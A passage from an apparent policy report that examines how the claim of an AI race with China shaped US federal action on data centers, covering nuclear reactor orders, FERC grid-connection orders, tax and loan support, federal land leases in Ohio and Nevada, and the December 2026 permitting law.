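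Construction is at an early stage. In August 2025, the Energy Department chose 11 projects for a related program to test new reactors under the department's own authority. Aalo Atomics, one of the companies behind those projects, broke ground that month at Idaho National Laboratory on a 10-megawatt reactor and planned to put a small data center beside it. The Virginia campus would need 50 reactors of that size. In November 2025, another company, Valar Atomics, achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in an experiment with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the experiment was not designed to produce electricity.

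The reactor order clearly passes the text test, since national security is in its title and it names AI data centers. It fails the legal test because the exemptions from NRC licensing do not depend on an emergency. On the counterfactual test, the military part would probably exist without the race claim, since the Pentagon was already developing a mobile reactor and Trump had ordered work on small reactors for defense in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. The data center part is new. The Energy Department could have hosted test reactors for other reasons, but calling a company's data center a defense facility would have been much harder without a claim that AI is vital to national security.

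## Federal pressure to connect data centers to the grid sooner

Waiting for a grid connection is often the longest delay a data center developer faces. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to shorten that wait by setting federal rules for connecting large loads, which FERC had historically left to others.

### From request to power

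The developer of the hypothetical 500-megawatt campus first asks the utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. The next steps vary by region. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes in detail the procedure in New England, where the applicant submits technical data and deposits. Engineers then calculate which lines the new demand would overload, how much current would flow through the equipment in a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance.

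Data centers can destabilize the grid by disconnecting from it all at once. On July 22, 2026, data centers using nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line, according to PJM (2026). That is about as much power as eight of the hypothetical campuses would use. The event affected voltage and frequency across the grid that serves most of eastern North America, though PJM handled it safely.

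If it cannot carry the new load, a second study specifies the lines, transformers and substations the grid needs and estimates their cost. The tariff, a public document of prices and terms that regulators approve, determines who pays. The utility then builds the equipment and turns on the site's power.

Speculative requests can make this process much slower. A developer who wants one campus may ask several utilities for power and build wherever the answer comes first. Suppose a utility can study four requests a year, one at a time, and twelve are ahead of the Virginia campus. The campus waits three years for its study to begin. If nine of the twelve are from developers who will build elsewhere, the wait without them would be nine months. Withdrawals cause further delay when engineers have to redo a study that assumed the canceled project would be built.

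PJM has no regional queue for large loads and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, according to PJM (2026). Duplicate requests can therefore inflate its forecasts, and PJM's *Planning* warns about counting the same data center twice. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of new power supply for data centers. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports an analysts' estimate that the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts. Some of the demand removed from the forecasts may still arrive later.

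Who pays for grid upgrades depends on the tariff. Suppose the campus needs $200 million of new lines in a region whose customers, including the campus, use 20,000 megawatts at the busiest hour. The developer pays the full amount if the tariff assigns the cost to whoever caused it. If the tariff instead divides the cost by share of peak demand, the developer pays 2.5%, or $5 million, and the other customers pay $195 million. Spreading the cost can be fair when other customers also use the new lines. But if the developer cancels after the utility has built them, the other customers may have to pay the full $200 million unless a contract protects them.

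### Wright's proposal

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) contains the letter Wright sent to FERC and a draft notice with fourteen principles for a national rule. The rule would cover new loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission system. Wright took the threshold from FERC's 2003 rule for large power plants and asked whether a rule for loads needed a threshold.

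Wright's main idea for saving time was to reward flexibility with faster studies of "curtailable" loads, which the grid operator can order to use less power when supplies are short. If the Virginia campus agreed to cut its use during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain, connecting it might require far fewer upgrades. Wright asked whether engineers could finish studies of such loads in 60 days.

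He also wanted engineers to study loads and power plants together, and to consider only the power a combined site would exchange with the grid. In his example, a 500-megawatt load shares a site with a 600-megawatt power plant. The owner could ask for the right to send 100 megawatts to the grid and take nothing from it, and the study would cover only those 100 megawatts. The site would need equipment to keep it within that limit.

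Other principles would make connecting more demanding. Developers would pay deposits, show that their projects were ready and face penalties for withdrawing. They would pay for all the network upgrades that the studies assigned to them, though Wright asked whether they should later get some of the money back as credits. An owner who wanted to divert an existing power plant's output to a new data center next door would have to pay for any upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable and wait until they were in service.

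Wright gave FERC until April 30, 2026, to take final action. In his letter, he justified the urgency with two policy goals, "revitalizing domestic manufacturing" and "driving American AI innovation", and wrote that both would need extraordinary amounts of electricity. Neither the letter nor the proposal mentions China, a race or national security. The footnote to the phrase about AI cites a White House fact sheet on using AI to find cures for childhood cancer. The proposal also cites the Energy Department's July 2025 grid study, which warned of an "AI arms race", but only as evidence that demand is growing.

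Wright therefore relies little on AI leadership in the text. His case for a rule rests mainly on growing demand and fair access to the grid, and both arguments would apply equally to many new steel mills.

### A rarely used power

Wright relied on section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, the 1977 law that created his department. That section lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for final action. FERC must consider the proposal and act on it but does not have to adopt it, as Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* explains.

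*Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) calls the section 403 power "seldom-used". In the best-known earlier case, Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed in 2017 that FERC guarantee the income of coal and nuclear plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site. FERC unanimously rejected the idea in January 2018. Wright could therefore use section 403 to put a subject on FERC's agenda, but FERC did not have to adopt the rule he wanted.

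### Why states objected

The law firm Bracewell (2025) noted that a federal rule about connecting data centers could intrude on the states' authority over retail regulation, because data centers are retail customers. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, described the plan as a proposal to "federalize" these connections. If a state lost control over when a 500-megawatt customer connected, it would still have to ensure there was enough power and decide how much of the cost to add to household bills.

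Wright had answered this objection in advance, arguing that anyone who connects to the transmission system does so to get interstate transmission service, which FERC regulates, and that his proposal would not regulate retail prices or the siting of power plants. He also admitted that FERC had not previously claimed authority over connecting loads. Both readings of the statute are reasonable, since the same wire serves a retail customer and is part of an interstate network.

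Money was the other main concern. The consumer advocates of Pennsylvania and Delaware noted that the price PJM pays power plants to be available had reached $329.17 per megawatt per day for 2026–27, or about $120,000 per megawatt per year (Joint Consumer Advocates). The Kansas utility commission and others asked FERC to make sure large loads did not burden other customers unfairly. The permitting law of December 2026 has since required that data centers be charged for grid costs.

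### FERC starts with PJM

FERC had begun work on part of the problem before Wright wrote to it. In February 2025 it opened a case about data centers in PJM's region that connect directly to a power plant's site. Developers like this arrangement, called co-location, because it can reduce the amount of power they need from the grid. But PJM's tariff was unclear about what such a data center had to pay for and which rules it had to follow.

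On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that the tariff was unjust and unreasonable and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains how they work. Suppose the Virginia campus stood beside a 400-megawatt power plant. Under "firm contract demand" service, it could reserve 100 megawatts from the grid. PJM would plan for only that amount, and the campus would face a penalty for taking more. Under "non-firm" service, it would take power only when the grid had room, and PJM would cut it off before firm customers. A campus that wanted full service could use interruptible service until the utility finished the upgrades.

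Such a campus might avoid years of construction in return for accepting limits on its grid use. FERC insisted that those limits be enforceable, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026). It then took written evidence on prices and terms before settling them in June 2026. It accepted only part of PJM's draft tariff language and told PJM to revise the rest, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026).

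### The missed deadline and the six orders

FERC invited comments on Wright's proposal four days after he sent it, then gave people extra time to respond. Its staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages. On April 16, 2026, two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC agreed there was an "urgent need for thoughtful reforms" and said it would act, but it did not adopt a rule.

FERC voted unanimously on June 18, seven weeks after the deadline, to issue orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load*. Each operator had 60 days to show why its tariff was still fair without specific rules for large loads, or to propose changes. Other parties then had 30 days to respond. FERC offered to pause a case for up to 90 days if an operator was preparing its own proposal, and told the operators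 not to disrupt existing deals.

The orders cover applications and studies, upgrade costs, co-location, services for flexible loads, and power plants built near the loads they serve. FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts instead of Wright's 20. In the New England order, it objected that the tariff did not specify how the operator would study a large load within 60 to 90 days. It also wanted a standard agreement for recovering upgrade costs, which would protect other customers if a project failed.

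FERC's model was the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. SPP had proposed rules that require up to three extra studies for a large load, with deposits of $100,000 or more to discourage speculative requests. SPP also lets a data center connect sooner by taking interruptible power for up to seven years while it waits for new lines or power plants.

The law firm Willkie (2026) reports that many people had expected FERC to propose a national rule. FERC explained that a single solution would not be the most efficient because the six regions differ in their markets, geography and progress so far. The New England case supports this. The region had only a couple of hundred megawatts of large loads in formal study, less than half the load of one Virginia campus, and the utility Eversource told FERC that prospective large customers there overwhelmingly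 preferred the existing retail arrangements.

FERC probably had a legal reason too. It wrote its orders mainly around the utilities and other companies that buy transmission service on a data center's behalf, and that service is already within its jurisdiction. This let FERC change how data centers get power without first settling whether it can regulate a retail customer's connection. The orders do not reach areas without a regional grid operator, including most of the Southeast, but FERC left Wright's docket open for possible action there, according to White & Case.

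The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted but had put the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this a duty rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

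### The dispute over who can cut off a data center

In July, consumer advocates from five states argued that FERC's order to PJM failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for abuses in its electricity markets, wanted large loads such as data centers to wait until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint, RTO Insider reported. PJM's board preferred that large loads either bring their own new power supply or accept that PJM could cut their use during shortages.

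On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of that plan as well. It found that PJM's rules for curtailing loads that lack matching new supply intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the question largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

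FERC thus used the states' argument about jurisdiction against a grid operator. This also benefits data center developers, who no longer face a regional rule that would cut off their power first in a shortage. But a state can still write such a rule to protect households.

### What the grid operators proposed

Most of the operators filed their proposals around November 16, 2026, when the 60 days plus a full 90-day pause ran out. Patel (2026) counted five that had filed by November 19 in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. Gayed (2026) counts all six in an investment newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*.

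PJM's Fast Energization proposal is the most ambitious on speed. PJM (2026) says it would cut the projected study time from two years to one by examining power plants and large loads together. Developers would have to put up money and demonstrate readiness earlier in the process, which should remove some speculative projects. According to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, the other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own power, and clearer information about costs.

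Shortening grid connection studies by a year may not bring power a year sooner. PJM acknowledged that new power plants and transmission lines are not being built fast enough to match demand, and that the speed of studies is the part its planners can influence (Isabel Miller, 2026, *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*). Some large customers also doubt that the studies would improve. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that combining everything in one "mega queue" would delay both power plants and customers. FERC now has to decide whether the proposals are fair.

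### Urgency without an emergency

In securitization theory's terms, FERC was the audience for Wright's request. It accepted that the matter was urgent but not that urgency justified skipping steps, so its response was not an exceptional measure. FERC took comments, missed Wright's deadline, let each operator defend its existing rules and gave other parties a chance to reply. Anyone harmed by a final decision can still ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court.

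The process still favored speed. FERC began with a preliminary finding against the operators and gave them short deadlines. Few households could read a 1,067-page filing without help from a state consumer advocate. A shorter study could also miss a danger like the one that appeared on July 22. But the changes take little say away from neighbors, who never had much part in the engineering studies, and the state hearings on new transmission lines remain.

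The agencies made the race claim to the public but hardly used it in the documents that a court would review. Neither Wright's proposal nor the New England order gives rivalry with China or national security as a reason. In the order, FERC mentions national security only when it summarizes comments from Google and others, and it bases its findings on unclear and possibly unfair tariffs. In its press release for the same set of orders, however, FERC promises to help with "leading the global race on artificial intelligence", and the Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders as critical to national security.

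The proposal and the orders also fail the legal test because, unlike the emergency orders for coal plants, they do not depend on a finding of danger. Section 403 lets the secretary propose a rule at any time, and the section of the Federal Power Act that FERC used requires only a finding that terms are unfair or discriminatory.

Much of this would probably have happened without the claim of an AI race with China. The PJM case began eight months before Wright's letter, SPP wrote its own rules, and developers, utilities and consumer advocates all wanted clearer rules. New England is the best evidence that federal pressure made a difference. FERC conceded that its concerns might be less urgent there, yet it gave the region the same 60 days as PJM. Without Wright's proposal, FERC might well have waited until more data centers applied. But growing demand alone could have led Wright to make that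 proposal, even if China had no AI industry.

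## Public money and federal land for data centers

Governments can make a data center cheaper through tax breaks, loans and grants, and the federal government can also provide land. The largest tax breaks are older than the claim of an AI race with China or cover many industries. The claim has had more influence on the use of federal land.

### How each kind of support works

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Virginia campus buys $1 billion of servers. Under the ordinary federal schedule, it could deduct 20% of the price from its taxable income in the first year and the rest over the next five. A July 2025 tax law lets it deduct the whole price in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, this cuts the first year's tax by $210 million instead of $42 million. The company pays more tax in later years, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. A company without profits gains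 little at first. Congress first allowed full write-offs in 2010 and revived them in 2017, for equipment in nearly every industry.

A state sales-tax exemption is a permanent saving. At a 6% rate, it would save the developer $60 million on the same servers, and more each time the developer replaced them. Virginia's exemption is more than a decade old. States offer these exemptions mainly to compete with one another. States can also reduce developers' property taxes, which usually pay for schools and other local services. In August 2026 a Nevada legislative committee agreed to draft a bill on scaling back the state's tax breaks for data centers, according to the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*.

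The federal tax credit for chip factories cuts a company's tax bill by 35% of its qualifying investment. If Congress extended the credit to AI data centers, as OpenAI has asked, the developer of a $15 billion campus could save about $5 billion.

The government can also give a company a grant, or take shares in return for the money. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but the government then has a financial interest in a company it regulates.

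With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose a bank wants 8% interest on a $10 billion loan to a data center developer but accepts 5% with a guarantee. The developer saves $300 million a year, and the government may never pay anything. But if the developer fails, taxpayers could owe billions, depending on how much the bank recovers by selling the buildings and aging servers.

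The Energy Department already runs a large loan program for energy and manufacturing projects, which Congress created in 2005. The climate law of 2022 let the department guarantee up to $250 billion of loans under one part of the program, according to the Federal Register's *Loan Guarantees for Clean Energy Projects* (2023). These loans can help data centers indirectly. In November 2025, for example, the department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity.

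### The money and land in the July 2025 order

The White House fact sheet on the July permitting order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), lists financial support first. Trump told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that "could include" loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy a project's product. He also asked agencies to list existing programs that could help. The order created no fund and named no amount, and agencies can spend only what Congress has appropriated.

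Trump directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal sites for data centers, and to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get them. He required competition only for leases on military land, where data centers would have to support the military's own needs. The law on military leases requires rent of at least fair market value, in cash or in services, and lets states and local governments tax the tenant's interest in the property. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to bid for land at five bases.

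### OpenAI's request for a "backstop"

Before Trump signed the order, OpenAI had asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles the US government can direct" to companies building AI infrastructure, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). It made the request in the March 2025 submission that warned of China overtaking the United States by 2030. OpenAI also cited China in October when it requested the chip credit.

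In early November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further and suggested a government "backstop" for data center investment. A guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing", she said, because investors did not know how long AI data centers would remain useful (AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025)). That uncertainty is also a good reason for taxpayers to hesitate, because the government would recover little from a failed project if the servers lost their value quickly.

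After heavy criticism, Friar retracted the suggestion. She still argued that American strength in technology depended on building industrial capacity, as quoted in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centers, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories.

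The White House also refused, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI" (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*). He reasoned that the country had at least five leading AI developers and others would replace any that failed. A day later, unnamed officials ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

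Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website that Friar's retraction did not cover OpenAI's written requests for loans and tax credits.

The dispute shows a limit to the race claim. Sacks believed the United States was in an AI race with China and still refused, arguing that the country could lead in AI without saving a particular company. His argument would be weaker against a request from the whole industry, such as a tax credit open to every developer.

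### A former uranium plant in Ohio

OpenAI later obtained a financing guarantee from Nvidia, the company that makes most of its chips, for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is the developer. The campus would use 10 gigawatts, as much as 20 of the hypothetical Virginia sites, and cost more than $500 billion including chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026).

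Nvidia first discussed a guarantee of about $250 billion. It then reduced the initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*), and the announced figure was $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computing equipment are under way. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the campus (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*). A private company was thus willing to take on some of the risk that Friar had wanted the government to bear, in exchange for a large captive customer.

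The government's part in the project began with land. The campus includes part of the Portsmouth site, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. In 2025, the Energy Department listed Portsmouth among 16 federal sites as possible locations for data centers, according to Newsday (2026). In July of that year, the department chose four other sites for its first projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

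The Portsmouth project nevertheless moved faster. On March 20, 2026, the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio, and the partners held a groundbreaking the same day. The Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet on the partnership mentions no competition for the site and traces parts of the agreement to a trade deal with Japan.

An SB Energy affiliate has leased an initial 189 acres or so of the federal site. During the first phase, the tenant studies whether and how it can build there, and the lease requires a report on the land's environmental condition. SB Energy has also agreed to pay for faster cleanup of the site, $4.2 billion of power lines built with AEP Ohio, and $40 million in benefits to nearby communities, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the project's estimated cost. The fact sheet gives neither the rent nor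 the length of the lease, so taxpayers cannot use it to judge whether the land is cheap.

The environmental review of the federal land has been brief so far. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) exempted the tenant's site study from further review on April 29, almost six weeks after the groundbreaking. The exemption does not cover construction.

Most of the campus would stand on private land. SB Energy's application for the FAST-41 permitting list, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes about 2,700 acres next to the federal site. The company needs an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers for that land, which triggers an environmental assessment, and federal wildlife experts have to consider the effects on bats.

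The entry on the list, the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), covers only two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres. The developer, SB Energy, plans 17, according to *SB Energy* in the trade directory Baxtel. In October, the company said clearing and grading would start within weeks. By late November, agencies had completed two of the four federal reviews and permits, and after an extension in September they expected to finish by January 29, 2027.

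SB Energy expects no federal financing for the data center itself. But under the trade deal, Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the company's 9.2 gigawatts of gas power, through an award by the Commerce Department. Because the money comes from Japan, Congress did not have to vote on it as it would on an ordinary grant.

The US government also controls the site's power. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) reported in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. Getting that power could be worth more than a cheaper loan to a company that would otherwise wait years for electricity. Lutnick's role also gives him considerable influence over which AI developer expands first.

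The selection at Savannah River was more open. In September 2025 the Energy Department asked companies for proposals for Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho, but had not yet done so for Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that manages Savannah River, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease. Amentum proposes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own power, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. NNSA (2026) cautioned that the selection is not a final award, and the project still needs permits and safety reviews.

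### A data center that moved half a mile

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West. In June 2026 it approved its first data center, on about 80 acres near Boulder City, Nevada.

The developer, Townsite Solar 2, first applied to build on city land. The city's planning board voted against the project, and the developer withdrew its application before the council could decide. It then moved the proposed site less than half a mile, to federal land (E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center*). Local zoning generally does not bind a project on federal land, so the city no longer had a vote on it. Mayor Joe Hardy complained that BLM had not contacted the city, although the site is within the city's jurisdiction and would rely on local utilities and emergency services (Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city is appealing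 a federally-approved data center* (2026)).

Projects on federal land normally need an environmental review, which projects on private land often avoid. BLM skipped most of the review for this data center because it decided that the project was substantially the same as a 19-megawatt solar farm that the developer already had permission to build on the site. BLM had studied the solar farm in 2023, so it did no new study for the data center and took no public comment.

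The data center differs considerably from the solar farm. It would use 167 megawatts, more than three times Boulder City's peak demand. Building it could take more than 560 acre-feet of water, compared with 25 for the solar farm, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026). The larger figure assumes that the developer uses 500,000 gallons every day for a year. The developer also planned to operate the data center for at least 50 years, but the permit lasts 27.5 years.

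The city and two environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the department. On September 1, Judge David Gunter halted construction during the appeal. He found the projects "fundamentally dissimilar" and wrote that no BLM document had ever analyzed the environmental harms of a data center. He also ruled that the city's possible loss of $2.3 million a year in tax revenue outweighed the developer's temporary losses. The board considered the government's AI priority and then applied its usual standard for environmental reviews, according to *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) by the law firm Beatty Wozniak.

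A few weeks later BLM asked for its approval to be set aside so that it could reconsider. BLM could still complete a proper study, hold a comment period and approve the project again over the city's objections. On December 2, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the data center as a proposal.

In *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, Groetzinger (2026) reports that BLM has received at least 16 more proposals, including one for a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho. Groetzinger, who writes for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, argues that BLM is using the wrong kind of permission. It gave Townsite a right-of-way, which federal law allows for listed uses such as pipelines, roads and power plants. Data centers are not on the list, but the list ends with other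 facilities "in the public interest". She thinks that phrase cannot cover a warehouse of servers that mainly benefits private companies.

BLM could meet her objection by using a lease, as it does for marinas and farms. Its leasing rules generally call for public notice and competitive bids, so the choice also affects whether others can compete for the land. The government could reply that AI infrastructure serves the public by protecting national security. The race claim would then help determine what the law permits, but no court has ruled on this use of the phrase.

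A state can still deny state tax breaks to a project on federal land. Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, has said that the tax break the state gave Townsite for its solar farm cannot be transferred to the data center.

### What the race claim explains

| Support | Text test | Legal test | Likely without the race claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full write-off of equipment | Fails | Fails | Yes, since Congress first allowed it in 2010 and it covers most industries |
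| Virginia's sales-tax exemption | Fails | Fails | Yes, to compete with other states |
| Energy Department loan program | Fails | Fails | Yes, since Congress created it in 2005 |
| Funding and land provisions of the July 2025 order | Pass on national security, without naming China | Fail | Partly |

The first three programs would exist without the claim of a race with China. The AI boom has made them much more expensive, because a tax break for servers costs more when companies buy more servers. This increase did not require lawmakers to accept any new claim about China.

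The effect of the race claim is harder to judge for federal land. Energy Department officials often refer to the race, and when they chose the first four sites, they compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb (Department of Energy). But those remarks appear in press releases, which do not count for the text test. Neither the exemption for the Ohio site study nor the Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* mentions China. The bureau's notice cites the July order, innovation and economic growth.

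Biden had also offered federal land to AI companies, so a program like this would probably exist under either president, though the terms might have been very different. Biden's requirement for hourly clean power would have ruled out ordinary gas plants as the main supply for a data center on the leased land in Ohio. The race claim is only one possible reason Trump dropped that requirement.

No one can credibly put a dollar figure on the race claim's effect. The effect is clearest in the priority that agencies give to AI on federal land, and perhaps in BLM's haste at Townsite. A former BLM official told the Boulder City Review's sister paper that the bureau had stretched the law there to comply with Trump's order. The $33.3 billion for gas plants in Ohio is the largest sum that officials have linked to the race, but it came out of a trade negotiation, and Japan might have invested the money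 in another American industry without the demand for AI.

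## The permitting law of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes how federal agencies review and approve power lines, pipelines, power plants and many other projects. Most of the measures covered so far came from the president and his agencies, but this one needed majorities in both houses of Congress, so it is a good test of whether lawmakers accepted the claim of an AI race with China.

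### Fewer reviews and weaker lawsuits

Federal agencies must still study the environmental effects of their decisions under NEPA, but fewer decisions will need a detailed study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the version that senators introduced in September widened the list of actions that need no review and let agencies combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project. It also let agencies rely on an equivalent state, tribal or federal review instead of doing their own. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a critical memo on the October text, the lawyer David Bookbinder objects that the bill set no standard for judging whether the substitute review was adequate.

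Congress also wrote new exclusions into the bill. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) lists certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and some small infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026) also lists replacing wires on existing power lines, which could help data centers by letting the same line carry more power.

The reviews that remain will have firm deadlines, and agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. One change, however, adds a requirement to reviews. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the deal, lists a legal guarantee of public comment among the NEPA reforms. Several agencies, including the Interior Department, had made comment on draft impact statements optional in 2025.

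The law cuts the deadline for suing over a project's environmental review from as long as six years to 150 days, and only people who commented during the public comment period can sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A judge who finds a flaw in the review can no longer cancel the approval and stop construction, and can only send the review back to the agency for correction.

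The 150-day limit is probably the least important of these changes. Even Bookbinder thinks it gives people who took part in a review enough time to decide whether to sue. The bill he analyzed also sends cases straight to an appeals court, where a one-page petition is enough to start a case.

The limit on what judges can do matters much more. Suppose the hypothetical Virginia campus needs an individual permit for its stream crossing, and a court finds that the Army Corps of Engineers failed to study the effect on a wetland. The developer can keep building the road while the Corps corrects its study, and the wetland may be gone by the time the Corps finishes. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, Sankar (2026) argues on behalf of Earthjustice that this makes NEPA virtually impossible to enforce against an agency acting in bad faith. Supporters can reply that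 agencies win most of these cases on appeal, so long construction delays often protect nothing. That is a good argument for faster courts, but it does not explain why a neighbor who proves a violation should be unable to stop the work.

### Water, wildlife and historic places

The law extends the Corps' general permits for filling small areas of wetland from five years to ten, so the public will have half as many chances to comment on them. It also limits the power of states and tribes to block a federal permit by withholding a water quality certificate.

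The bill sets timelines for consultations with federal wildlife experts on endangered species and lets states take over some of that work. It also defines what counts as the best available scientific evidence. Agencies still have to carry out reviews and consultations, so Bookbinder's claim that the bill "effectively repeals" both NEPA and the Endangered Species Act is an exaggeration, but opponents will find it harder to challenge the results.

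Tribes have objected most strongly to the changes to the National Historic Preservation Act. Section 106 requires agencies to consider how a project would affect historic places, including places sacred to tribes. According to the Institute for Progress, the bill legally requires consultation but gives agencies more power over the final decision and limits lawsuits. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, a Democrat who favors faster permitting, voted against the bill because of these changes. Edwards (2026) reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that Cortez Masto said the bill ignored what tribes had told Congress.

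### Protection for permits already issued

The law makes it harder for the government to withdraw a permit after granting it. The Institute for Progress presents this as protection against political abuse. The Interior Department's suspension of five offshore wind farms in December 2025 shows why developers wanted this protection, which should make such a suspension harder to repeat.

Bookbinder considers this the worst part of the bill. He argues that the government could never tighten a permit's conditions, even if circumstances changed, and that the bill limits enforcement of all federal laws against any project with a federal permit. If he is right, a single wetland permit could shield a data center from enforcement of laws unrelated to wetlands. The protection could also restrict a future government that wanted to slow AI development.

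### Who pays for data centers

The law will probably help data centers most through its transmission provisions. It widens federal authority over interstate transmission and requires regional grid operators to coordinate their plans, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that new connections commonly take four to seven years where the grid is short of capacity, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*. They also counted 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data centers in Pennsylvania, where only 1.5 gigawatts are operating. Many of those proposals may be speculative, but building even a few would require new power lines.

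In return, large data centers must pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. FERC has 90 days to propose the rules. Under rules like those the sponsors describe, the Virginia campus in the earlier example would pay the full $200 million for its new lines instead of $5 million.

Supporters have described the scope of this requirement differently. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic sponsor, said that it covers "current and future data centers", while Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of new ones, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). The difference matters in places that already have many data centers, such as Northern Virginia.

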